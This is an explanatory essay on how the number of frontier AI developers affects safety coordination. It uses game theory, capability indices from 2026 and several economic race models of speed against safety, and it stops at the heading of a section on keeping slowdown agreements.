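# Few or many AI developers: how the distribution of advanced capability affects coordination on safety

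## What bipolar and multipolar mean for AI, and how capability is spread today

In international relations, polarity means the number of great powers in the world. A system with one dominant state is unipolar, a system with two is bipolar, and a system with three or more is multipolar. The Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union is the standard example of bipolarity. Historians often cite nineteenth-century Europe, where several great powers met periodically to settle their disputes, as an example of multipolarity. Political scientists still disagree about which arrangement is more stable.

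People who work on AI policy have adopted this vocabulary because the most capable AI systems also come from a small number of places. *Frontier developers* are the companies or state projects that build models at or near the best current capability. They compete, and safety work takes time that a rival can use to get ahead. If all of them agreed to take that time, none would fall behind by doing so. Two developers would have fewer interests to reconcile than ten, but it is unclear whether they would reach such an agreement more easily, because each would have a single rival to fear.

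For AI, a *pole* is a state or company whose capability is close enough to the best that no agreement works without it. A bipolar distribution has two poles and a multipolar one has three or more. Which actors count as poles depends largely on how one defines "close enough".

Discussions of polarity in AI often conflate the number of actors, the gap between them, and whether the actors are companies or states. Two developers count as two actors whether their models are equally good or a year apart, but the gap affects whether either can slow down. A developer with a year's lead can slow down for months and still be ahead, while one whose rival has an equally good model may fall behind if it pauses at all. The number of actors also depends on whether one counts companies or the states they are based in. Five American companies and one Chinese company are six actors for antitrust purposes but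 two for diplomacy.

"Multipolar" can describe the distribution of capability while advanced AI is being developed or afterwards. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for a world after the arrival of machines far more capable than people, in which several powerful agencies coexist. He contrasted this with a "singleton", a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level. The distribution can change between the two periods. Ten companies could compete until one pulls so far ahead that it becomes a singleton, or two companies could build the technology and then see it spread to hundreds of owners. Agreements on safety depend mainly on the distribution during development, since developers have to make them before very powerful systems exist. Expectations about the aftermath also matter, because a developer that expects the winner to take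 everything has more reason to hurry.

### What developers could agree on

*Safety coordination* is any arrangement in which developers or states accept limits or duties for safety because others do too. A company that delays a model because its own tests went badly is showing restraint without coordinating.

The mildest form of coordination is a shared standard. Developers might commit to the same tests before release, or to the same level of security for the files that contain a model. Another form is information sharing, in which developers tell each other about accidents, attacks or dangerous abilities they have found. This can be useful even if only some developers take part, although each risks giving away commercial secrets.

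*Pacing* is more demanding. It means deliberately developing AI more slowly than one could, so that safety work can catch up. The behaviour of developers outside the agreement matters a great deal, because any that continue at full speed gain ground every month. One way to bring about pacing is to limit *compute*, the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. A limit could apply to a single training run or to all the compute a company owns.

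ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from December 2026, distinguishes restrictions on what companies put into development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate AI research, from rules that make companies delay releasing finished models for longer safety tests. Only the restrictions on inputs count as pacing, because a company's internal models can keep improving as fast as before during a release delay.

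### Two games

Whether such an arrangement holds depends on what each developer gains by staying in it. Two simple models from game theory describe the problem. In both, developers A and B each choose either to be careful, taking time for safety work, or to rush. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher is better.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best result for a developer is to rush while the other is careful.

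| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. A does better by rushing in either case, and the same is true for B, so both rush and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. This result is the table's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual care is not an equilibrium, because either developer could move from 3 to 4 by rushing. A promise to be careful does not help unless something else, such as a penalty or the prospect of future dealings, changes the payoffs.

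The assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, swaps the two best outcomes. Mutual care is now worth more than winning by haste.

| Assurance game | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This table has two Nash equilibria, one where both developers are careful and one where both rush. In each, neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. A's best choice depends on *p*, its estimate of the probability that B will be careful. Being careful gives A an expected payoff of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and rushing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so being careful is better when *p* is above one half. If the payoff for being the only careful developer were −2 instead of 1, A would need to be more than 80% sure that B will be careful.

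Developers in a prisoner's dilemma need enforcement to cooperate, but developers in an assurance game need good reason to trust each other, and a reliable way to see what the other is doing may be enough.

Which game describes AI depends largely on how dangerous developers believe it is. A developer that thinks a reckless winner would probably be ruined along with everyone else is in something like an assurance game. One that thinks the danger is modest and the prize is lasting is in a prisoner's dilemma. Developers in the same contest can hold different beliefs. If A has the payoffs of the assurance game and B those of the prisoner's dilemma, B will rush whatever A does. A would be cautious if B were, but it will rush too because it knows B will.

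### How capability is spread among companies

Two composite scores show fairly well how close the companies are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, a gap in points can be roughly converted into months. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the second score, the Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

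Counted by company, the frontier looked close to bipolar in late October 2026. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its index on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. The two companies held the top five places between them, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50.

That picture lasted less than two weeks. Google took first place with a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and then lost it to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It scored five points higher than its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which puts it at 62, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. The three companies' best models were then within five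 points of each other. An agreement designed for two companies in October would have left out the company that led the index days later.

The ECI gives a similar order. *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). At 14 points a year, that lead equals a little over four months of progress. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 in October, which an earlier issue described as the closest Google had come to the frontier since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). These gaps partly depend on when models are released, however. On the Artificial Analysis index, OpenAI was eight points behind when Fable 5.2 appeared and three points behind a week later.

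The leading model changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a count by Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee, who found that the lead on the ECI had changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. GPT-4 had led for about a year, OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead at just over three months, and the median model led for about seven weeks. Lee counted models rather than companies, so the figure overstates how often one company overtook another. For example, o1 replaced OpenAI's own o1-mini as the best reasoning model. Still, a seven-week lead gives a company little room to slow down on its own.

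It is often uncertain who leads. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72%. The leader also varies by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a record score of 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

User votes produce yet another ranking. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by an Elo rating of the kind used in chess. In the ranking for 23–29 November, reproduced in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google models held the first three places and Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth. OpenAI had no model in the overall top ten.

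| Developer | Artificial Analysis index, November 2026 | Arena rating, 23–29 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 65 | 1507 |
| OpenAI (US) | 62 | below the top ten |
| Google (US) | 60 | 1527 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | 47 | 1488 |

The Arena gaps are small. Under the usual Elo formula, the 39 points between Google and Moonshot mean that voters would prefer Google's answer about 56% of the time. Votes measure what people like, not what a model can do on hard problems, so the Artificial Analysis figures are probably the better guide to which developers belong in a safety agreement. Both rankings miss some models because companies keep them from the public. PYMNTS reports, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber is open only to approved security customers. A developer's true position may therefore be higher than its public ranking.

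### How capability is spread among states

Counting by country gives a much shorter list. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

More recent estimates are in the same range. ChinaTalk put the lag at six to seven months in December 2026. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from Tom's Hardware, suggested that the lag could grow to nine months. Chinese developers had been renting American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, but the US Department of Commerce had tightened the rules on such rentals. American companies had also made it harder to use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

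By one measure, however, the US lead over China has narrowed sharply. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the gap at 3%, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The analysis used LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4.

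Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of test. The October version of the Artificial Analysis index based 60% of the score on private test sets or held-out answers. With that change, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model went from three points to 12. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run or modify it. The strongest ones are mostly Chinese. Public questions can end up in training data, which may have inflated the scores of the trailing models. It is also hard to distinguish the leading models with a test on which they all score above 80%. The estimates of six months or more therefore look sounder than the 3% figure, but the gap quadrupled when the test changed, which is a reason for caution about any single number.

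For open-weight models, the lag depends on the measure in the same way. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or eight ECI points. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months, but the frontier seems to have moved unusually fast in that period. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 on its release in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153 five months earlier, but three days after Kimi's release OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight model in October matched the top closed models of six to seven months earlier.

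The 12-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index is for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public at the time. But 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, noted that the best models with published weights, from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 32, which left them 26 points behind.

Compute is more concentrated than capability. Bogaart and colleagues reported that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gave shares of 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. By its figures, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) in October 2025, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 together. Counts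 by location understate the compute available to Chinese developers, who also rent it abroad. The shares could also change quickly, because new capacity is doubling every nine months. At that pace, about three quarters of all AI compute is less than 18 months old.

Abecassis and colleagues call this structure bipolar and doubt that any mid-sized economy could join the frontier by itself. They use projections in which the cost of a leading training run rises from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, agrees that the United States and China are firmly in the lead, but thinks the AI industry may become multipolar as governments spend more on defence and try to depend less on foreign suppliers. Its argument mostly concerns the market for military and everyday applications, where a good-enough model will often do, so a country could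 do well there without becoming a pole at the frontier.

### How close is close enough

The number of poles therefore depends on how far behind the leader an actor can be and still count as a pole. The Artificial Analysis scores from November 2026 show how much this cutoff matters.

| Largest gap that still counts | Companies | States |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 (Anthropic) | 1 |
| 3 points | 2 (with OpenAI) | 1 |
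| 5 points | 3 (with Google) | 1 |
| 18 points | at least 5 (with Meta and Moonshot) | 2 |

The number of poles depends on how strict a standard we use, even when we count the same models. On a strict standard, the world has one pole by state and one or two by company. On a loose standard, it is bipolar by state and clearly multipolar by company.

The right standard for counting a country or developer as a pole depends on what the agreement is for. If the agreement is meant to slow AI development, it makes sense to measure the gap between competitors in time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. On this view, China counts as a pole for a year-long pause but not for a three-month one.

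However, the lead might not shrink by a month for every month of pause. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn closely from American work, through distillation and by using methods that American companies have already proven. If the leaders slow down, the followers have less to learn from and may slow down too. ChinaTalk therefore concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. In that case, China would not be a pole even for fairly long delays. But nobody has observed this situation, and officials may not want to rely on an estimate of it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks that fear of losing a race shapes the judgement more than the measurements do. If she is right,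 American policymakers will treat China as a pole whatever the indices show.

Whether an agreement against misuse needs a particular developer depends on what that developer's models can do, not on how far they are behind the leader's. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. Without human input, in an offline test environment, the model turned the fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome. GLM-5.3 scores less than half of what Claude Fable 5.2 does on the Artificial Analysis index, and Z.ai would not count as a pole by any of the standards in the table. But an agreement to keep this kind of ability away from criminals could not work without Z.ai,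 or without any other developer that publishes a model as capable.

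## How the number of competitors changes the incentive to cut safety

The payoffs in the two games above were assumptions. *Race models* are mathematical models in which competitors can give up some safety for a better chance of finishing first. Researchers use them to work out where such payoffs come from and how they change as more competitors join. In most of these models, risk rises with the number of competitors, but in one, a contest between exactly two is the most dangerous. The models differ mainly in whose carelessness can cause a disaster.

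### The race to build the first powerful AI

The best-known race model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

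A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* (*enmity*) is how much the team loses when a rival succeeds instead. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to *µ*, so ability matters more compared with haste when *µ* is larger. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is a big advantage if *µ* is 1 but a small one if *µ* is 10.

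How much safety a team chooses depends on what it knows. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same *s*. One team considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* and letting a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/*µ*. The cost is that its AI becomes more likely to fail, by ε. That only matters if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

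*s* = *µ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller.

This formula depends on *n* only through the downside of cutting safety. A slightly higher score is worth the same against one rival as against nine. But a team with nine rivals expects to lose, so the safety of its own AI matters less to it.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', less capable teams cut safety more. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), again capped at 1, and the most capable team still wins.

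If every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. The runner-up can win only if its safety is lower than the leader's safety, *s*, by at least Δ. Winning that way would give it a payoff of *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). The leader therefore has to cut its own safety until the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking it, which happens at *s* = Δ/*e*. This means a leader can take every precaution when it is far ahead but takes almost none when a rival is right behind it.

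With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the probability of disaster is as follows.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five makes the race more dangerous in every row. Without information, safety falls from 2/2 = 1 to 2/5 = 0.4. With full information, the average gap between the best two teams is *µ*/(*n* + 1), which shrinks from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

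An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the probability of disaster falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. A team cuts safety only if its capability is below 1.5 in a two-team race, or below 3 in a five-team race. The most capable team wins, so the winner has cut safety only if every team is below the threshold, which has a 14% chance of happening with two teams and 24% with five. But the best of five teams below the threshold is usually close to it and cuts very little. Its AI fails one time in six on average, compared with one in three for the best of two. One sixth of 24% is less than one third of 14%, so disaster is slightly less likely with five teams.

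This exception is fairly narrow. If the teams in the same example know everyone's capability, the risk rises from 12% with two teams to 27% with five. Even with private information, five teams are safer than two only when the race is already fairly safe. This requires *µ* to be above about 3.8, where the risk is about 5%. At the maximum enmity of 1, *µ* has to be above 7.3, where the risk is 2.5%.

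### What competitors know about each other

The table also suggests that a race is safer when teams know less about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and that full information is usually more dangerous than private information, except when both enmity and *µ* are low. If that is right, publishing rankings of AI models could make a race more dangerous.

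This result depends on the extreme assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied races that vary in decisiveness. In a more decisive race, a small lead raises the chance of winning by more, and luck matters less. They found that decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that learning about a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close may cut corners to get ahead.

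The preliminary draft of that work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports one set of simulations with two competitors in which public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness was above about 6. At that level, a team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has about a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races, public knowledge made disaster less likely. Competitors that could see they were far apart became more careful fairly quickly as luck grew more important. Those with only private information kept taking risks because they never learned that they were clearly ahead or behind.

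The same draft drops the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the loser's system is dangerous too, risk rises for two reasons. Losers tend to be the less capable competitors, which take fewer safety precautions. Each side also has less reason to take precautions, because the outcome depends partly on what the other side does.

Whether a closer race is more dangerous can depend on how hostile the competitors are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Emery and colleagues model states deciding whether to use a risky technology early. In their model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use it unless it catches up with the leader. The paper also cites a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk of disaster when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. The risk probably rises in the second case because a very hostile competitor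 that is far behind has little to lose by gambling.

These findings are hard to apply to current developers because each knows only part of what its rivals can do. Public indices show that the leading companies are close, but companies also keep some models private. It is also unclear how lasting an advantage the winner of their race would gain. Rivals usually overtake the best model within weeks, which suggests that a small lead matters little for now. But the same lead would matter far more to a developer that expects whoever first builds an AI able to automate research to win the whole race.

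### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines whether winning is worth the risk, a question Armstrong and colleagues do not address. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

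One analysis found that when a fixed pool of money and chips is split among more firms, the industry as a whole devotes more of it to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous when it arrives.

The model also has a critical market size, above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm. Firms race even above that size. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so if others are racing, it may as well try to win.

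A simple example with invented numbers shows how racing to build AGI can be rational. Suppose that AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which case every firm loses 20. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 10 and the others get nothing. A firm's expected value is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 if it wins and −0.4 × 20 = −8 if a rival wins. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which is worth 0. But a firm that expects someone else to build it will race, because −2 is better than −8.

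Making the catastrophe worse does not change this choice. If the loss from it is 200 instead of 20, winning is worth −74 and losing −80, and the difference is still 6. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has the same result in a model of when to deploy AGI. The loss is part of every player's payoff, so it cancels out and does not deter anyone. This depends on the risk being the same whoever wins. If a firm's own haste makes a catastrophe more likely, slowing down has some benefit for the firm, and that benefit is larger when the catastrophe is worse.

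When each firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because there is more to spend on precautions, but above the critical size they make it more dangerous. A limit on compute could therefore reduce safety in an industry of two firms and improve it in an industry of ten.

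### The price of one more month

A lab has more reason to slow down when more of the danger comes from its own work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this with a model of a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. A larger share ends the period sooner but leaves less time to learn how to make the AI safe.

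Gan measures danger as a *hazard*, the rate at which a catastrophe may occur at a given moment if it has not already happened. The cumulative hazard is the hazard added up over the whole period. A total of 1.39, for example, means a 75% probability of catastrophe. He defines the value of a month, *V*, as the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay.

Suppose one of *N* labs considers arriving a month later. In Gan's main version, each lab is responsible for one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so the benefit of its delay is *V*/*N*. The delay has two costs. The lab has to wait longer for its profits, which costs *r*, the monthly discount rate. It is also less likely to win the commercial prize, which costs *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Here *κ* measures how much the prize depends on arriving early, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Multiplying both sides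 by *N* gives the condition for accepting the delay:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

The right-hand side is the lab's "hurdle". Under a *common rule*, a limit that binds every lab, the hurdle is only *r*, because the labs take the whole hazard into account and all slow down together, so none loses its chance at the prize. The racing hurdle is higher partly because each lab ignores most of the danger it creates for others, which turns *r* into *Nr*. The rest of the increase, *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, comes from the contest for the prize.

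For three labs, Gan uses *r* = 0.25% a month, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5. The hurdle is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The 7.5% comes from the contest. The results for other numbers of labs are below.

| | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
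| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed stock of resources among the firms, while Gan gives each new lab its own compute. Both find that adding competitors increases the risk, so the result does not seem to depend on how resources are shared out.

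Gan stresses that the calibration is illustrative. The 75% for three labs and the 18 months are assumptions he took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose *κ* so that three racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The figures for two and four labs follow from these choices. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, not 69. Below about 12%, no value of *κ* fits the assumed research share, because impatience and the neglected hazard would already push labs above that share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of catastrophe of only 5% to 10%, although his figure should be higher than theirs because it assumes a fast takeoff is happening.

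More safety work does not remove the pressure to race. In Gan's model, when every lab raises the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk for three labs falls from 75% to 54%, but they also speed up until they use all their remaining compute for research. He therefore expects labs to race as fast as before under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits.

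Restraint by a single lab helps somewhat. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others slow from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are generally more optimistic and expect rivals to slow down when one firm convincingly commits to safety.

In Gan's model, how rivals respond when one lab shows a little restraint depends on the number of labs, *N*. Rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab's business is worth without it, and speed up if the prize is smaller. With two labs this threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three labs the prize has to be worth more than three times as much as each lab's business, and with five labs more than 15 times. A lab that wants to lead by example therefore has a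 much better chance with one rival than with four.

The link between the number of labs and their speed weakens if the model assumes that every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead of the others, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also moves everyone forward, so each takes the full hazard into account. The hurdle falls to *r*, as under a common rule, however many labs there are. In practice, companies publish late and keep some of their work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The hazard in the model also covers only loss of control over AI, not misuse by outsiders, which publication may make easier.

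The main version of Gan's model assumes that the total hazard is fixed, so a new lab makes each existing lab responsible for a smaller part of it. If each lab instead creates a fixed amount of hazard, his formula gives a hurdle of 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three labs, a new rival no longer makes each lab race harder. Total risk still rises in all the cases he calculated, from one lab to five, because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

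### When two competitors are the worst case

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, a year before his paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, Polborn (2025) reached a different conclusion about the effect of the number of competitors. In his model, each competitor decides how strictly to limit its technology. Looser limits make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, where some scientists feared that a nuclear explosion, no matter whose bomb caused it, might ignite the atmosphere.

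Since one competitor's recklessness is enough to ruin everyone, anyone more careful than the most reckless player gives up power without making the world safer. All competitors therefore end up with the same limits. Polborn then asks how loose those limits are in the best equilibrium. In an example where risk rises steadily as limits loosen, the probability of catastrophe is

(*N* − 1)*αv* / [(*N* − 1)*αv* + *N*(*N* + *v*)].

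Here *v* is the value of the prize divided by the loss from a catastrophe, and *α* measures how strongly looser limits improve the chance of winning. For a prize worth a tenth of the loss (*v* = 0.1), the formula gives these results.

| Competitors | Modest advantage from looser limits (*α* = 3) | Large advantage (*α* = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

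In Polborn's model, a race is most dangerous with two competitors and becomes safer with each additional one. Armstrong and colleagues usually find the opposite because, in their model, a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins. Winning becomes less likely as more teams join, so each team has less reason to worry about its own carelessness. In Polborn's model, a team's carelessness matters whoever wins, so adding competitors doesn't reduce this concern. It does reduce the gain from taking risks, because a small advantage is less likely to be enough to beat nine rivals than one.

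Polborn's result requires the prize to be worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe. He considers this a mild condition, because a competitor who valued the prize more highly would accept an even gamble between winning and ruin. The result also requires the most reckless competitor's valuation of the prize to stay the same as competitors are added. This condition looks harder to meet, because a new competitor may be the most reckless of all. If a third competitor with *v* = 0.5 joins the two in the *α* = 3 column, the risk rises from 6.7% to 22%. If *α* is high enough, all competitors abandon all limits, however many there are.

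Polborn's model also assumes that the danger is the same for every developer. Ten developers at the same level of recklessness are no more likely to cause a catastrophe than two, because the technology is either safe at that level or it is not. If developers' systems fail independently, however, each new developer adds risk. With a 5% chance of catastrophe each, two developers have a combined risk of about 10%, and five have about 23%. Companies build frontier models with similar methods, which favours Polborn's assumption, but they also make separate mistakes in training and security. The truth is probably somewhere in between, in which case adding developers could raise the total risk even if each one is a little more careful.

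### When competition rewards care

In the models so far, safety work only slows a developer down. But a company whose AI leaks data or gives harmful advice may lose customers to a rival. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that strong competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, and that this work is hard to distinguish from improving the product. The paper also predicts that companies will neglect rare catastrophes, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. This distinction seems sound, because customers can notice an unreliable product but cannot tell which company has done more to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

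*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines how competition affects when firms release a technology. In its model, two firms each have a technology that may be unsafe, and each can release it immediately or test it privately for one period. A firm that releases early and alone keeps more than half the market if its product is safe, even after the other firm enters. This advantage may come from user data and customers' reluctance to switch. It can also be seen as a reward for a product that has proved safe in use.

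Whether the firms rush depends on how large the advantage of being early is. Suppose each technology has a 20% chance of being unsafe, a safe product earns 1 per period when it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs 5 in liability. Testing finds every fault, and the two technologies' risks have a correlation of 0.5. If an early firm keeps 70% of the market, Choi and colleagues' formulas give the following profits over the two periods, in hundredths.

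| | B tests first | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | 44, 44 | 30, 38 |
| **A releases early** | 38, 30 | 34, 34 |

This is an assurance game, in which Choi and colleagues attribute early releases to "fear of missing out". If the early firm keeps 80% of the market instead of 70%, releasing alone earns 46 and being left behind earns 22. The firms are then in a prisoner's dilemma and both release early, even though the danger is the same. The incentive to rush is also stronger when the firms' technologies are more similar. If one is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm is more likely to face a rival later and gains more from an early lead.

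Competition can also delay releases. If tests are unreliable and the two technologies are very similar, a firm can learn from a rival's release whether its own product is safe. Each firm then prefers the other to go first, and they may wait even when both would earn more by releasing early. For a given advantage from being first, firms rush when the risk is low and wait for each other when it is higher. At still higher risk, neither firm releases early, with or without competition.

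This kind of waiting could make developers more careful about ordinary faults, but it would do little against the worst dangers. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm, but a developer cannot learn from a rival's mistake if neither survives it. They also study only two firms. A third would give the others another release to learn from, but also another rival that could get to market first.

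### From pressure to agreement

Most of these models assume that competitors are equally capable or that their abilities are drawn from the same range, so they reveal little about the effect of a newcomer that is far behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with full information, a new team that ends up in third place changes nothing, because the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. A seventh AI company two years behind the frontier would probably add less pressure than a third company level with the leaders. None of the models' numerical results are estimated from the behaviour of real AI companies.

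In these models, each competitor makes its own choice and cannot inspect or punish the others. In Gan's model, for example, each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period, so it cannot respond if a rival speeds up halfway through. Repeated contests, such as the one the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh modelled for two firms, allow such responses. A race model without them can show how strong the pressure to cut safety is, but not whether competitors could agree to resist it.

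Strong pressure makes agreement more valuable, so it does not necessarily make agreement less likely. In Gan's calibration, a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47 percentage points for two labs, 69 for three and 75 for four. The hurdle that tempts each lab to break the rule also rises, from 5.0% to 10.6% a month. Four labs would therefore have more reason than two to want a common rule, but each would also gain more by breaking it.

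## How an agreement to slow down is kept as the group grows

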